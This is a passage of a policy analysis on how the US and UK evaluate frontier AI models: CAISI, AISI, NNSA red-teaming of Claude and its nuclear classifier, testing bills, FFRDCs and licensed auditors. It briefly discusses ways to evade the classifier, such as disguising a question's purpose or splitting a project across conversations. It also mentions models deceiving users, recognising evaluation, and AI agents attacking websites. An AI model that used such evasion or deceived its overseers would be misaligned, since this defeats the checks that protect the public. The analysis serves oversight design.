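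NSA and CAISI could reasonably divide the work by subject. NSA could write and run the classified cyber tests, and CAISI could cover everything else, publish what it safely can, and remain the developers' point of contact. Britain did something similar with Zero Energy, which AISI ran and published with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. For this to work in the United States, CAISI would need to rejoin the meetings that the White House told it to leave.

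### The bill to put CAISI into law

On 25 June the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

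The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million and one to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Transformer explains that House rules prevented the committee from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Oddly, the $20 million is less than the $27 million the administration had requested for fiscal 2027.

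The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors.

Transformer argues that a statute would help shield the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The second claim is stronger, because an administration can't lawfully abolish a body that Congress has required it to keep. But in 2026 the White House left CAISI in place while removing its director, stopping its reports and keeping it out of meetings, and a law that only lists the centre's duties would still allow all three. Congress could close that gap by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary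 of each evaluation and send full results to the relevant committees.

### Is AISI better protected, or only better funded?

More money would not have prevented most of what happened to CAISI. Even with IFP's $84 million, the White House could still have dismissed Burns and halted the reports. But funding explains part of the difference in technical work, because a team three times the size can build harder tests and cover more risks.

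AISI's other advantage is political support. Its former chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Transformer reports that AISI gives its findings to regulators and that its interim director, appointed in 2025, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. Critics worried about CAISI's independence when its staff moved closer to the head of government, but AISI's leaders have been close to the prime minister for some time.

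So far this closeness has helped AISI speak openly. On 29 November its directors wrote to warn the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that could soon build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day. AISI released the Zero Energy results on 1 December and was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

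The contrast with Washington is striking, but the letter suited Burnham, who wants an international agreement on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Publishing a warning that supports his policy does not show that he would publish one that embarrassed him. AISI might find a serious flaw in a model that the government had just bought for its departments, or in one from a company whose investment ministers were seeking. No law would require ministers to let AISI publish the finding.

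AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, so its support does not depend on one politician. It also has a record of publishing its own mistakes, which makes it easier to notice if it suddenly stops. These habits offer real protection, but a determined government could break them. CAISI also had a habit of publishing reports, which lasted until June 2026.

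Both institutes also lack a safeguard that Triad has at Los Alamos. Informal requests outside Triad's contract must wait for a formal change, which leaves a record. CAISI's officials had no comparable rule to cite when they were asked to report to the White House. A government could give civil servants the same protection without hiring a contractor by requiring ministers or White House staff to put any instruction about an evaluation in writing and disclose it to the legislature.

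## Nuclear weapons laboratories as testers of AI models

Weapons specialists at NNSA began testing Anthropic's model, Claude, in April 2024, four months before CAISI signed its first agreements with developers. NNSA pays contractors to run the government's laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, so this work is the closest thing to a trial of the GOCO arrangement on frontier AI. The testing has covered only one hazard, and most of the results are secret.

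### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic could not determine by itself whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the information needed to check Claude's answers is classified. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have that information, but they could not enter classified questions into a commercial chatbot.

Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first such test of a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA specialists red-teamed the model, meaning they acted as attackers and tried to make it reveal dangerous information. The pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to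 run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

These tests took place after deployment. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet a month before the work began, and it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months before the pilot's planned end. NNSA could help Anthropic improve its safeguards, but the tests came too late to influence the release of either model.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, after a year of red teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's team. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

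The two sides then had to test the classifier without revealing NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

The government cleverly kept the secret knowledge and gave the company only what it needed to act on it. The case is less informative about contractors, because Anthropic credited NNSA staff with the red teaming, and NNSA and the national laboratories jointly with the classifier, without distinguishing federal employees from contractors' employees.

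### What the 96% figure measures

The test set contained more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled 96.2% of them correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

Those figures also reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind there were. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so if *h* is the concerning share of the set, 5.2% of *h* must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%. That makes *h* about 73%. For a set of 300, the results would look like this:

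| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts (about 220) | about 208 | about 12 |
| Benign prompts (about 80) | 0 | about 80 |

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of getting all 80 right. In real use, almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose people hold 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics, 100 of them concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 but, with a false alarm rate of 1%, would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

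The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

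The indicators and the example prompts both came from NNSA, and Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of testing, so the detection rate measures how well the classifier recognises the kind of question its makers had in mind. It might miss a skilled attacker who disguises the purpose of a question or spreads a project over many innocent-looking conversations. The detection rate also doesn't measure how much Claude knows about building a weapon. The red teaming examined this, but its results are still secret.

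### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over how the military could use it (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

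The order also mattered to the laboratories as customers. Livermore had made Claude available to its workforce of nearly 10,000, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found federally funded laboratories unsure whether they could keep using it without risking their government work.

It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued after the review. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model in June, so the order did not end all government testing of Claude. Still, employing scientists through a contractor did not obviously protect the laboratories from a dispute between the President and a developer. Any future ban of this kind should exempt testing, because a government that distrusts a company has more reason to examine its models.

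### What the laboratories have and what they may lack

The clearest advantage of the nuclear weapons laboratories is their classified knowledge. They also have staff with security clearances, whereas a new institute could wait months for each recruit to be cleared.

The weapons laboratories also have secure computers. Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, has 2,560 chips that each combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. That is five times the upper estimate of what an enlarged CAISI would need, although researchers already use Venado for other work. In June 2026, NNSA and Amazon Web Services opened a cloud for Secret information and Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design (NNSA 2026).

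The weapons laboratories' skill at elicitation is harder to judge than their ability to recognize a dangerous answer. AISI publishes its methods and budgets for some tests, so outsiders can see where it might have underestimated a model. NNSA and Anthropic have published no comparable account of their red teaming. A weapons designer working through a chat window might miss what the model could do with simulation software and several days.

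The weapons laboratories' experience outside nuclear weapons is uneven. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing how well models reason, and planned to use Venado to study safeguards against biological threats, according to NNSA (2025). There is much less public evidence that the laboratories can test whether a model deceives its users or recognises that it is being evaluated.

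Speed may be the larger problem. Sixteen months passed between the first tests and the announcement of the classifier. Some of that time went into setting up a new kind of partnership, so testing a second model should take less. But even if it went much faster, it could miss the 30-day limit in the executive order of June 2026.

### Partners of the companies they would test

The laboratories also depend on AI developers for their own research. In August 2025 Venado began running OpenAI's reasoning models for scientists at all three weapons laboratories, who use them for work such as studying how plutonium ages. NNSA reported at the time that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

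The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI, extends these ties. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as combining the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI capabilities in one system. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the programme, and the department selected 278 projects, according to Exchange Monitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). NNSA has already used AI to help develop Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle, and says that doing so saved time and money (NNSA, 2026).

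In return, developers want data from the laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that developers are running short of good training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data from simulations that few others can run. People also move between the two sides. For example, Anthropic included former Energy Department leaders on its national security advisory council (Anthropic, 2025).

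A laboratory manager who received an alarming report on an OpenAI model would therefore have to consider how it might affect a partnership that hundreds of projects relied on. Other evaluators who need access from a company face the same pressure, but a harsh finding here might also take away the laboratory's own tools. A laboratory that runs a model on weapons data does have a strong reason to learn about its flaws, and its scientists see how the model fails through daily use. This gives the laboratory reason to tell the developer about a flaw, but much less reason to tell the public or recommend delaying a release.

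NNSA could put testing in a separate office, with its own budget and managers who have no connection to the partnerships. Having one laboratory test a model that another has adopted would help less, because all three weapons laboratories share Venado.

CSIS also warns that these partnerships give spies more ways to break in. A thief seeking a company's model weights might break into a system close to nuclear research, and the government could mistake the theft for an attack on its weapons programme. A laboratory that held several developers' weights would be an even more attractive target, so it would need to keep the weights well away from its weapons work.

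### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require

All this testing has depended on developers' consent. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would make testing compulsory and put the Energy Department in charge.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 16,000 top-end processors, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about six months to perform that many. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. This requirement would limit the secretary's power, but it would also slow changes to the threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

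Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. This is much more access than AISI and CAISI usually get. A developer that refused could not release the model to anyone outside the company, even as a free download. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

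The bill requires a developer to participate in testing and supply what the secretary asks for, but it does not require the developer to pass anything, and it gives nobody the power to reject a model because of its results. Some coverage overstated the bill by describing it as an approval scheme. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval", and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that models would have to meet safety criteria.

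There is still some basis for reading the bill as an approval requirement, because it sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests or stop requesting material. A hostile secretary could delay a release with repeated requests, and a friendly one could ask for very little. A fixed testing period would reduce both risks.

### Who would do the testing

The bill places the programme "within the Department of Energy" and gives the secretary 90 days to establish it. It does not mention NNSA, the national laboratories or CAISI, and it authorises no money. The secretary could hire civil servants or assign the work to the laboratories under their existing management and operating contracts. Most of the department's technical experts work for contractors, so the secretary is more likely to use the laboratories, with a small federal office giving them instructions and receiving the results.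 That office would need enough expertise to specify the work and judge its quality, and NNSA already has too few people to oversee its weapons contractors.

Ninety days is also very little time. AISI's experts took five months to build Zero Energy, and the programme would have to cover far more than cyber attacks. The bill calls for data on the likelihood of loss of control, use as a weapon by hostile powers, threats to infrastructure, deception by the model, and erosion of civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". Weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of labour markets, and no test before release could measure a model's effect on them. The bill also defines loss of control loosely, including any case in which a model behaves contrary to its instructions, which could cover an ordinary software fault.

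Two practical gaps in the bill could matter more. It sets no security standard for storing the weights it allows the secretary to demand, and it does not say who would pay if somebody stole them. A laboratory's contract could cover both points, but developers would want them settled before handing anything over.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bill argue that voluntary testing is inadequate. In a September 2026 letter asking for a vote, the sponsors wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and pointed to recent attacks by AI agents on public websites and systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, in which its president, Brad Carson, called the bill a serious attempt at transparency and accountability.

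MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, says the information the bill would give the government is valuable. The secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The paper says the bill should also address other countries' models and require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The bill's ban on release would not cover internal use. The duty to provide material might apply more widely, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start training such a model.

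Opponents mostly object to regulation itself. When the bill appeared, the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). A year later Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. A programme that could not reject a model would be a modest burden by the standards of aviation or medicine. Developers have most reason to resist handing over weights and training data, which is a heavier demand.

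A more specific objection to the Energy Department is that it would be promoting AI through the Genesis Mission while testing it for danger. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, and critics argued that it put promotion first. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The conflict would be milder under S. 2938 because the tester it would create could not license models, but the same secretary would be responsible for both the partnerships and any test results that embarrassed the partners.

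Those objections carry less weight if the department tests only for nuclear risks, where nobody else has the necessary knowledge. In July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, proposed this in the ATOMIC Act, which would have the national laboratories do the work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the tests would look for outputs such as weapon-making instructions and Restricted Data, and for deceptive behaviour related to nuclear weapons or facilities.

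| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, deception, civil liberties, competition and jobs | Nuclear risks |
| Who must take part | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The largest developers, including those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years |
| What they provide | Code, data, weights and technical details, on request | Secure access and technical information |
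| Trade secrets | No specific protection | Protected |
| Duration | Seven years | Seven years |

The narrower bill fits the laboratories' proven strengths much better. But it would leave CAISI or another tester to cover cyber attacks, biology and most loss-of-control risks, and developers might have to deal with two agencies.

Neither bill looked close to becoming law in autumn 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate commerce committee when its sponsors introduced it, and a year later they were still asking for a vote. Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Wider Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Within days a Republican objection blocked a separate bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican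 objection*). Hawley was by then also planning a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

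## Federally funded research centres and the proposal to create one for AI

The weapons laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An agency can give this status to a research body that an outside organisation runs for it. Twelve agencies sponsored 42 of these centres in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). In fiscal 2020 the centres accounted for $15.4 billion, about a tenth of federal spending on research and development. The Commerce Department already sponsors one for cyber security. It could sponsor another for AI without the special legal authority it might need for an M&O contract.

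### What the rules require

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* reserves FFRDC status for special long-term research needs that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A centre gets more access than an ordinary contractor to sensitive government data, other companies' proprietary information, and government staff and facilities. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. An AI testing centre would need this access because it would handle classified reference answers and developers' trade secrets.

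Privileged access would also help a centre win other government work, so it may not bid against other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. It can work for other customers if the private sector can't do the job. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* lets sponsors exempt the operator's parent organisation from the bidding ban. The parent of an AI centre might also want to sell services to AI developers, so the sponsor would need to restrict that in the agreement.

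The agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the work, and how well and how economically the centre has performed. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* requires an agency creating a centre to show that existing sources cannot meet its need and that it has enough expertise to judge the centre's work. Under the regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending money on a new centre, but this requirement does not cover the Commerce Department. Congress also renewed a ban on new Defense Department centres every year from 1993 to at least 2021.

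### When an FFRDC is also a GOCO laboratory

"GOCO" describes who owns and runs a site, while "FFRDC" describes the relationship between a sponsor and a research body. The Congressional Research Service calls FFRDCs government-owned and GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) calls them privately owned, but neither description fits all of them.

The Energy Department's 16 contractor-run national laboratories are both federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) sites. Their operating contracts also serve as their sponsoring agreements, under a contract clause titled the Department of Energy's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024). MITRE, a nonprofit, runs six FFRDCs for various agencies but works largely from its own offices. The Y-12 uranium plant is a GOCO site but not an FFRDC, because FFRDCs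 may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress allows it. Universities run similar bodies for the Defense Department, called university affiliated research centers, which have an educational mission and more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for contracts.

The regulation requires the sponsor to settle in advance who owns a centre's assets. An AI centre could start sooner if its operator owned secure premises, but the government might lose the use of them if it later changed operator.

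### What two existing centres show

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California builds robotic spacecraft for NASA. After the National Academies recommended in 2011 that NASA begin a mission to return samples from Mars, NASA decided to send a rover and told JPL to build and operate it. The rover, Perseverance, is a good example of how the relationship should work, because NASA chose the goal and JPL had the engineering skills to reach it, which it had maintained over decades of earlier missions.

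NASA has never tested whether another operator could run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory better. The California Institute of Technology has run the laboratory since the 1930s, and NASA has renewed the institute's contract without competition since 1958. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors, although the rules required it to, and so could not tell whether it was getting the best value.

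In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that it would open the next contract to competition. Aviation Week (2026) reported that MITRE, Lockheed Martin and Boeing were among the organisations that had registered for a briefing the previous year. According to NASA's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement* (2026), the new contract will start in October 2028, more than two years after the announcement. A space laboratory can wait that long, but if an AI testing body had to wait as long to replace a poor operator, several generations of tests might become obsolete.

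An AI centre would more closely resemble the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department. The institute dates from 1984, has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, and works on AI for defence. Its survival shows that the government can sustain a large centre in a fast-changing technical field.

It is harder to tell whether anyone else could do the institute's work. When the sponsor reviewed the need for the institute, it asked 91 government customers what alternatives they had looked for. Some had searched the internet or contacted known providers and concluded there was no feasible substitute, according to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022). But these customers had already chosen the institute, so their answers are weak evidence.

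### Renewal, mission creep and cost

The Defense Department renews the contracts for all ten of its centres without competition, which the law allows. GAO found that every sponsor had considered alternatives first. For the Center for Naval Analyses, a consultant started with 1,645 possible alternatives and picked 21 for closer study. All 21 had the skills needed in their own fields, but the Navy kept the existing centre because no other organisation covered every field. A sponsor that wants every skill in one place will nearly always choose the incumbent, because the incumbent's past work has shaped the list of skills.

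The Energy Department's experience suggests that competition changes less than its supporters hope. By 2008 the department had opened 13 laboratory contracts to competition. The incumbent won two of them and belonged to the winning team in another eight. The department later wrote that most new contractors had not outperformed the old ones. It estimated that a competition takes about 18 months and costs each bidder $3 million to $5 million. The threat of losing the contract may still make an operator work harder, but these results don't measure that.

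Mission creep is the gradual spread of a centre into work outside its purpose. Customers pay for most centres project by project, so a centre can grow by accepting more kinds of work. Congress limits this growth at the defence centres by capping the staff time they can spend on Defense Department work. The cap was 6,053 staff years in fiscal 2021. The Energy Department relies on its own checks, but GAO found in 2013 that the department applied them inconsistently to laboratories' work for other customers. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) warned of unnecessary overlap among Homeland Security's research projects.

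The auditors' main complaint about cost is that sponsors know too little about it. GAO reported in 2019 that the Energy Department's yearly evaluations of its contractors contained too little information to judge their overall cost performance. Sponsors of six of the ten defence centres told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness. Without such information, a five-year review can easily become a formality. An AI sponsor could avoid some of this problem by recording the cost of each test from the start.

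### Three proposals for AI

The Federation of American Scientists has published three proposals for expanding the government's ability to test AI, but only one would create a new FFRDC.

| | National AI Laboratory | Defence centres as assessors | Enlarged CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | New FFRDC | Existing FFRDCs with a new task | Part of NIST |
| **Employer of the testers** | An outside operator | The present operators | The government |
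| **Time needed** | About 18 months to establish | Contracts already in place | 18 months or more to full capacity |
| **Who would check the work** | CAISI | The agencies that make the final decision | GAO and the National Academies |

The National AI Laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and advise the Commerce Department on standards and export controls. The Federation of American Scientists suggests two sizes. The smaller would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the larger to the Software Engineering Institute in staff and budget. Either version would be at risk of mission creep, because the laboratory would also help promote American AI exports. That could put it under pressure to play down flaws in American models.

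The second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), responds to Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA would both help set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. To provide that check, the Defense Department would appoint some of its existing centres as independent assessors, while government agencies kept the final decision. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

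The third, "A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security", from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes enlarging CAISI within NIST rather than creating a new laboratory. The government would employ the testers, so the center would be a GOGO institute, not an FFRDC. A statute would make its director the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council on AI risks.

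### How long each would take

The 18-month timeline for the National AI Laboratory may be optimistic. Commerce gave notice of its cyber security centre in April 2013 and took 17 months just to award the contract to MITRE. After the award, the operator of an AI laboratory would still have to hire testers, obtain security clearances and build tests. If Commerce gave notice in January 2027, the operator might start in the middle of 2028. A test as demanding as Zero Energy would take about five more months to build, so it would be ready around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

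The defence centres could start much sooner, because they already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The proposal concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. To meet the executive order's 30-day limit, the assessors would need to prepare their tests in advance and work alongside NSA instead of waiting for its results.

The cap on staff time is a smaller obstacle. The 80 to 150 technical staff proposed for an enlarged CAISI would use only 1.3% to 2.5% of the defence centres' 2021 limit. But defence officials told GAO that demand already exceeded the limit, so even a small AI team could displace other work. The cap does not apply to work for other agencies, so Homeland Security or Commerce could pay for the assessments instead, with the sponsor's approval.

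The plan for an enlarged CAISI called for full capacity by early 2027, a date CAISI will miss on its present budget. Expanding CAISI could still bring benefits sooner than creating a new laboratory. Its present staff could keep testing while the centre grew, and under the plan they would borrow the Energy Department's classified computers within the first six months. Construction of CAISI's own high-security facility would begin only after a year. Until it was ready, the centre would have to find another secure site or avoid tests that required it to host a developer's weights.

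### Whether the pay advantage is real

An FFRDC's operator can pay more than the civil service. The laboratory proposal relies heavily on this to compete with AI companies, but does not show that existing centres pay AI researchers close to industry rates. The Software Engineering Institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which is less than the $195,200 civil-service pay cap even though it covers offices, computers and all other expenses as well as salaries.

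The average is a poor guide to what the institute pays its best people, but it shows how hard it would be to match industry pay on the same budget. Fifty senior researchers at $976,000 each, the lower end of the Federation's estimate of industry pay, would cost about $49 million a year. That would take more than a third of the budget to pay 7% of the staff. A smaller laboratory could hire fewer testers and pay them more, but Commerce would have to accept a narrower range of work.

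The Federation also expects researchers to accept lower pay in exchange for the freedom to choose important problems and publish their results. This is plausible, since some researchers have left industry for universities despite large pay cuts. But the rules for FFRDCs do not guarantee a right to publish, so Commerce would need to put one in the contract, as the government did at Los Alamos.

Testers who own shares in AI companies would have a conflict of interest under any of these arrangements. The Defense Department requires staff who can influence findings at its centres to declare their financial interests every year. It tightened its rules after the president of one centre resigned over a perceived conflict of interest.

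The defence centres already employ technical staff with experience in AI and cyber security, but that experience does not guarantee skill at elicitation. Before relying on a centre, the government could have it retest a model that CAISI had already examined, without showing it CAISI's results. An enlarged CAISI could offer higher pay only through the existing exceptions to the government's pay rules.

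### Who would check the work

The laboratory proposal names CAISI as the source of the expertise needed to judge the new FFRDC. CAISI has about 30 staff. If they all stopped testing models and oversaw a laboratory of 700 instead, there would be one official for every 23 contractor employees. NNSA has one for every 33, which has proved too few. The smaller version of the laboratory is more realistic, since its 60 people would mean two contractor employees for each CAISI employee. Even then, CAISI would need more stable leadership than it had in 2026.

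Commerce would also have to show that no existing organisation could do the job. The laboratory proposal argues that the Software Engineering Institute serves defence and that MITRE's cyber security centre has too narrow a mission. But if the proposal for defence assessors is right, existing centres can already judge the cyber abilities of frontier models. Commerce would have a stronger case for a laboratory that focused on risks outside cyber security and on the science of measurement.

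The Defense Department is large enough to oversee its centres, but one of the proposed assessors would not be independent of NSA. According to GAO, NSA's research directorate is the primary sponsor of the Center for Communications and Computing, and a primary sponsor approves a centre's work and assesses its performance every year. NSA would be assessing a centre whose job was to find NSA's mistakes. The other three candidates are sponsored elsewhere in the Defense Department, which is better, although NSA belongs to the department too. The proposal is more convincing about independence from AI developers, because restrictions on outside work keep the centres from relying on developers' money. Sending any disagreement between an assessor and NSA to the relevant committees of Congress would make the check harder to ignore.

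An enlarged CAISI would avoid having a small office supervise a large contractor, but it would still need someone else to check its work. The Federation proposes a GAO review after three years and a National Academies study of the centre's scientific rigour. Three years is a long time in AI testing, so the centre would also need other teams to repeat some of its tests much sooner.

The Federation presents an enlarged CAISI and the National AI Laboratory as complementary, and the order in which the government built them would matter. If CAISI grew first, it could train the officials needed to write the laboratory's contract and judge its first results. If Commerce created the laboratory first, its operator could hire away the few people at CAISI able to oversee it.

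## Licensed auditors, contracted testers and institutes hosted outside government

A government can have models tested without owning a laboratory or employing the testers. It can license private auditors and make developers hire them, pay outside specialists for particular tests, or give the job to a university or a group of existing research bodies. The government then doesn't have to find premises or recruit a large staff, but the testers work for an employer that may have other customers.

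### Auditors under the draft Great American AI Act

The Obernolte-Trahan draft of the Great American AI Act would create independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by CAISI to audit AI developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one and give it sufficient access to company material. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, and whether that framework reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. It would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could request its reports.

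The first of those checks is much easier than the second. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, but judging whether the promises are adequate requires a way of measuring the danger, which even the scheme's supporters admit is missing. A member of Fathom, which devised the scheme and has promoted it in several states, wrote in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs".

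The developer would choose its auditor from CAISI's list and would presumably pay it, the arrangement that led to false pollution readings in Gujarat. The draft's main protection is CAISI's power to revoke the licence of an auditor that seriously failed to stay independent, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. An auditor with few other customers would fear losing its licence, but CAISI would need to recognise obsolete methods to act on them. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI and would also let it collect fees from auditors and large developers. If Congress passed the draft without appropriating the $100 million, CAISI's present staff would have to license the auditors and review their reports on top of their own testing.

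The scheme's timing could weaken it in two ways. The audits would take place twice a year, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, but developers can release several models between audits. CAISI's authorities would also end three years after the law took effect, Roll Call reports, so a company deciding whether to hire testers and build secure premises could not count on demand after that.

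An auditor could not stop a release. If a developer ignored it, the auditor could refer violations to the US attorney general, or to a state attorney general who had signed up for referrals. A developer that broke the draft's transparency rules, including the duty to comply with its own framework, could be fined up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. A year of maximum fines would come to $365 million, or 73% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. That would matter much less to the largest companies. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writes that Anthropic has deals for $500 billion worth of computing. The summary gives no procedure for settling disputes over whether a framework is adequate, although a new danger would be likely to cause one.

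Auditors would also be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Few firms would accept the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But financial auditors are careful partly because investors can sue them, and immunity would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work. A narrower immunity, which an auditor would lose if it ignored its own test results, would keep some of the threat of lawsuits.

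### What the developers propose

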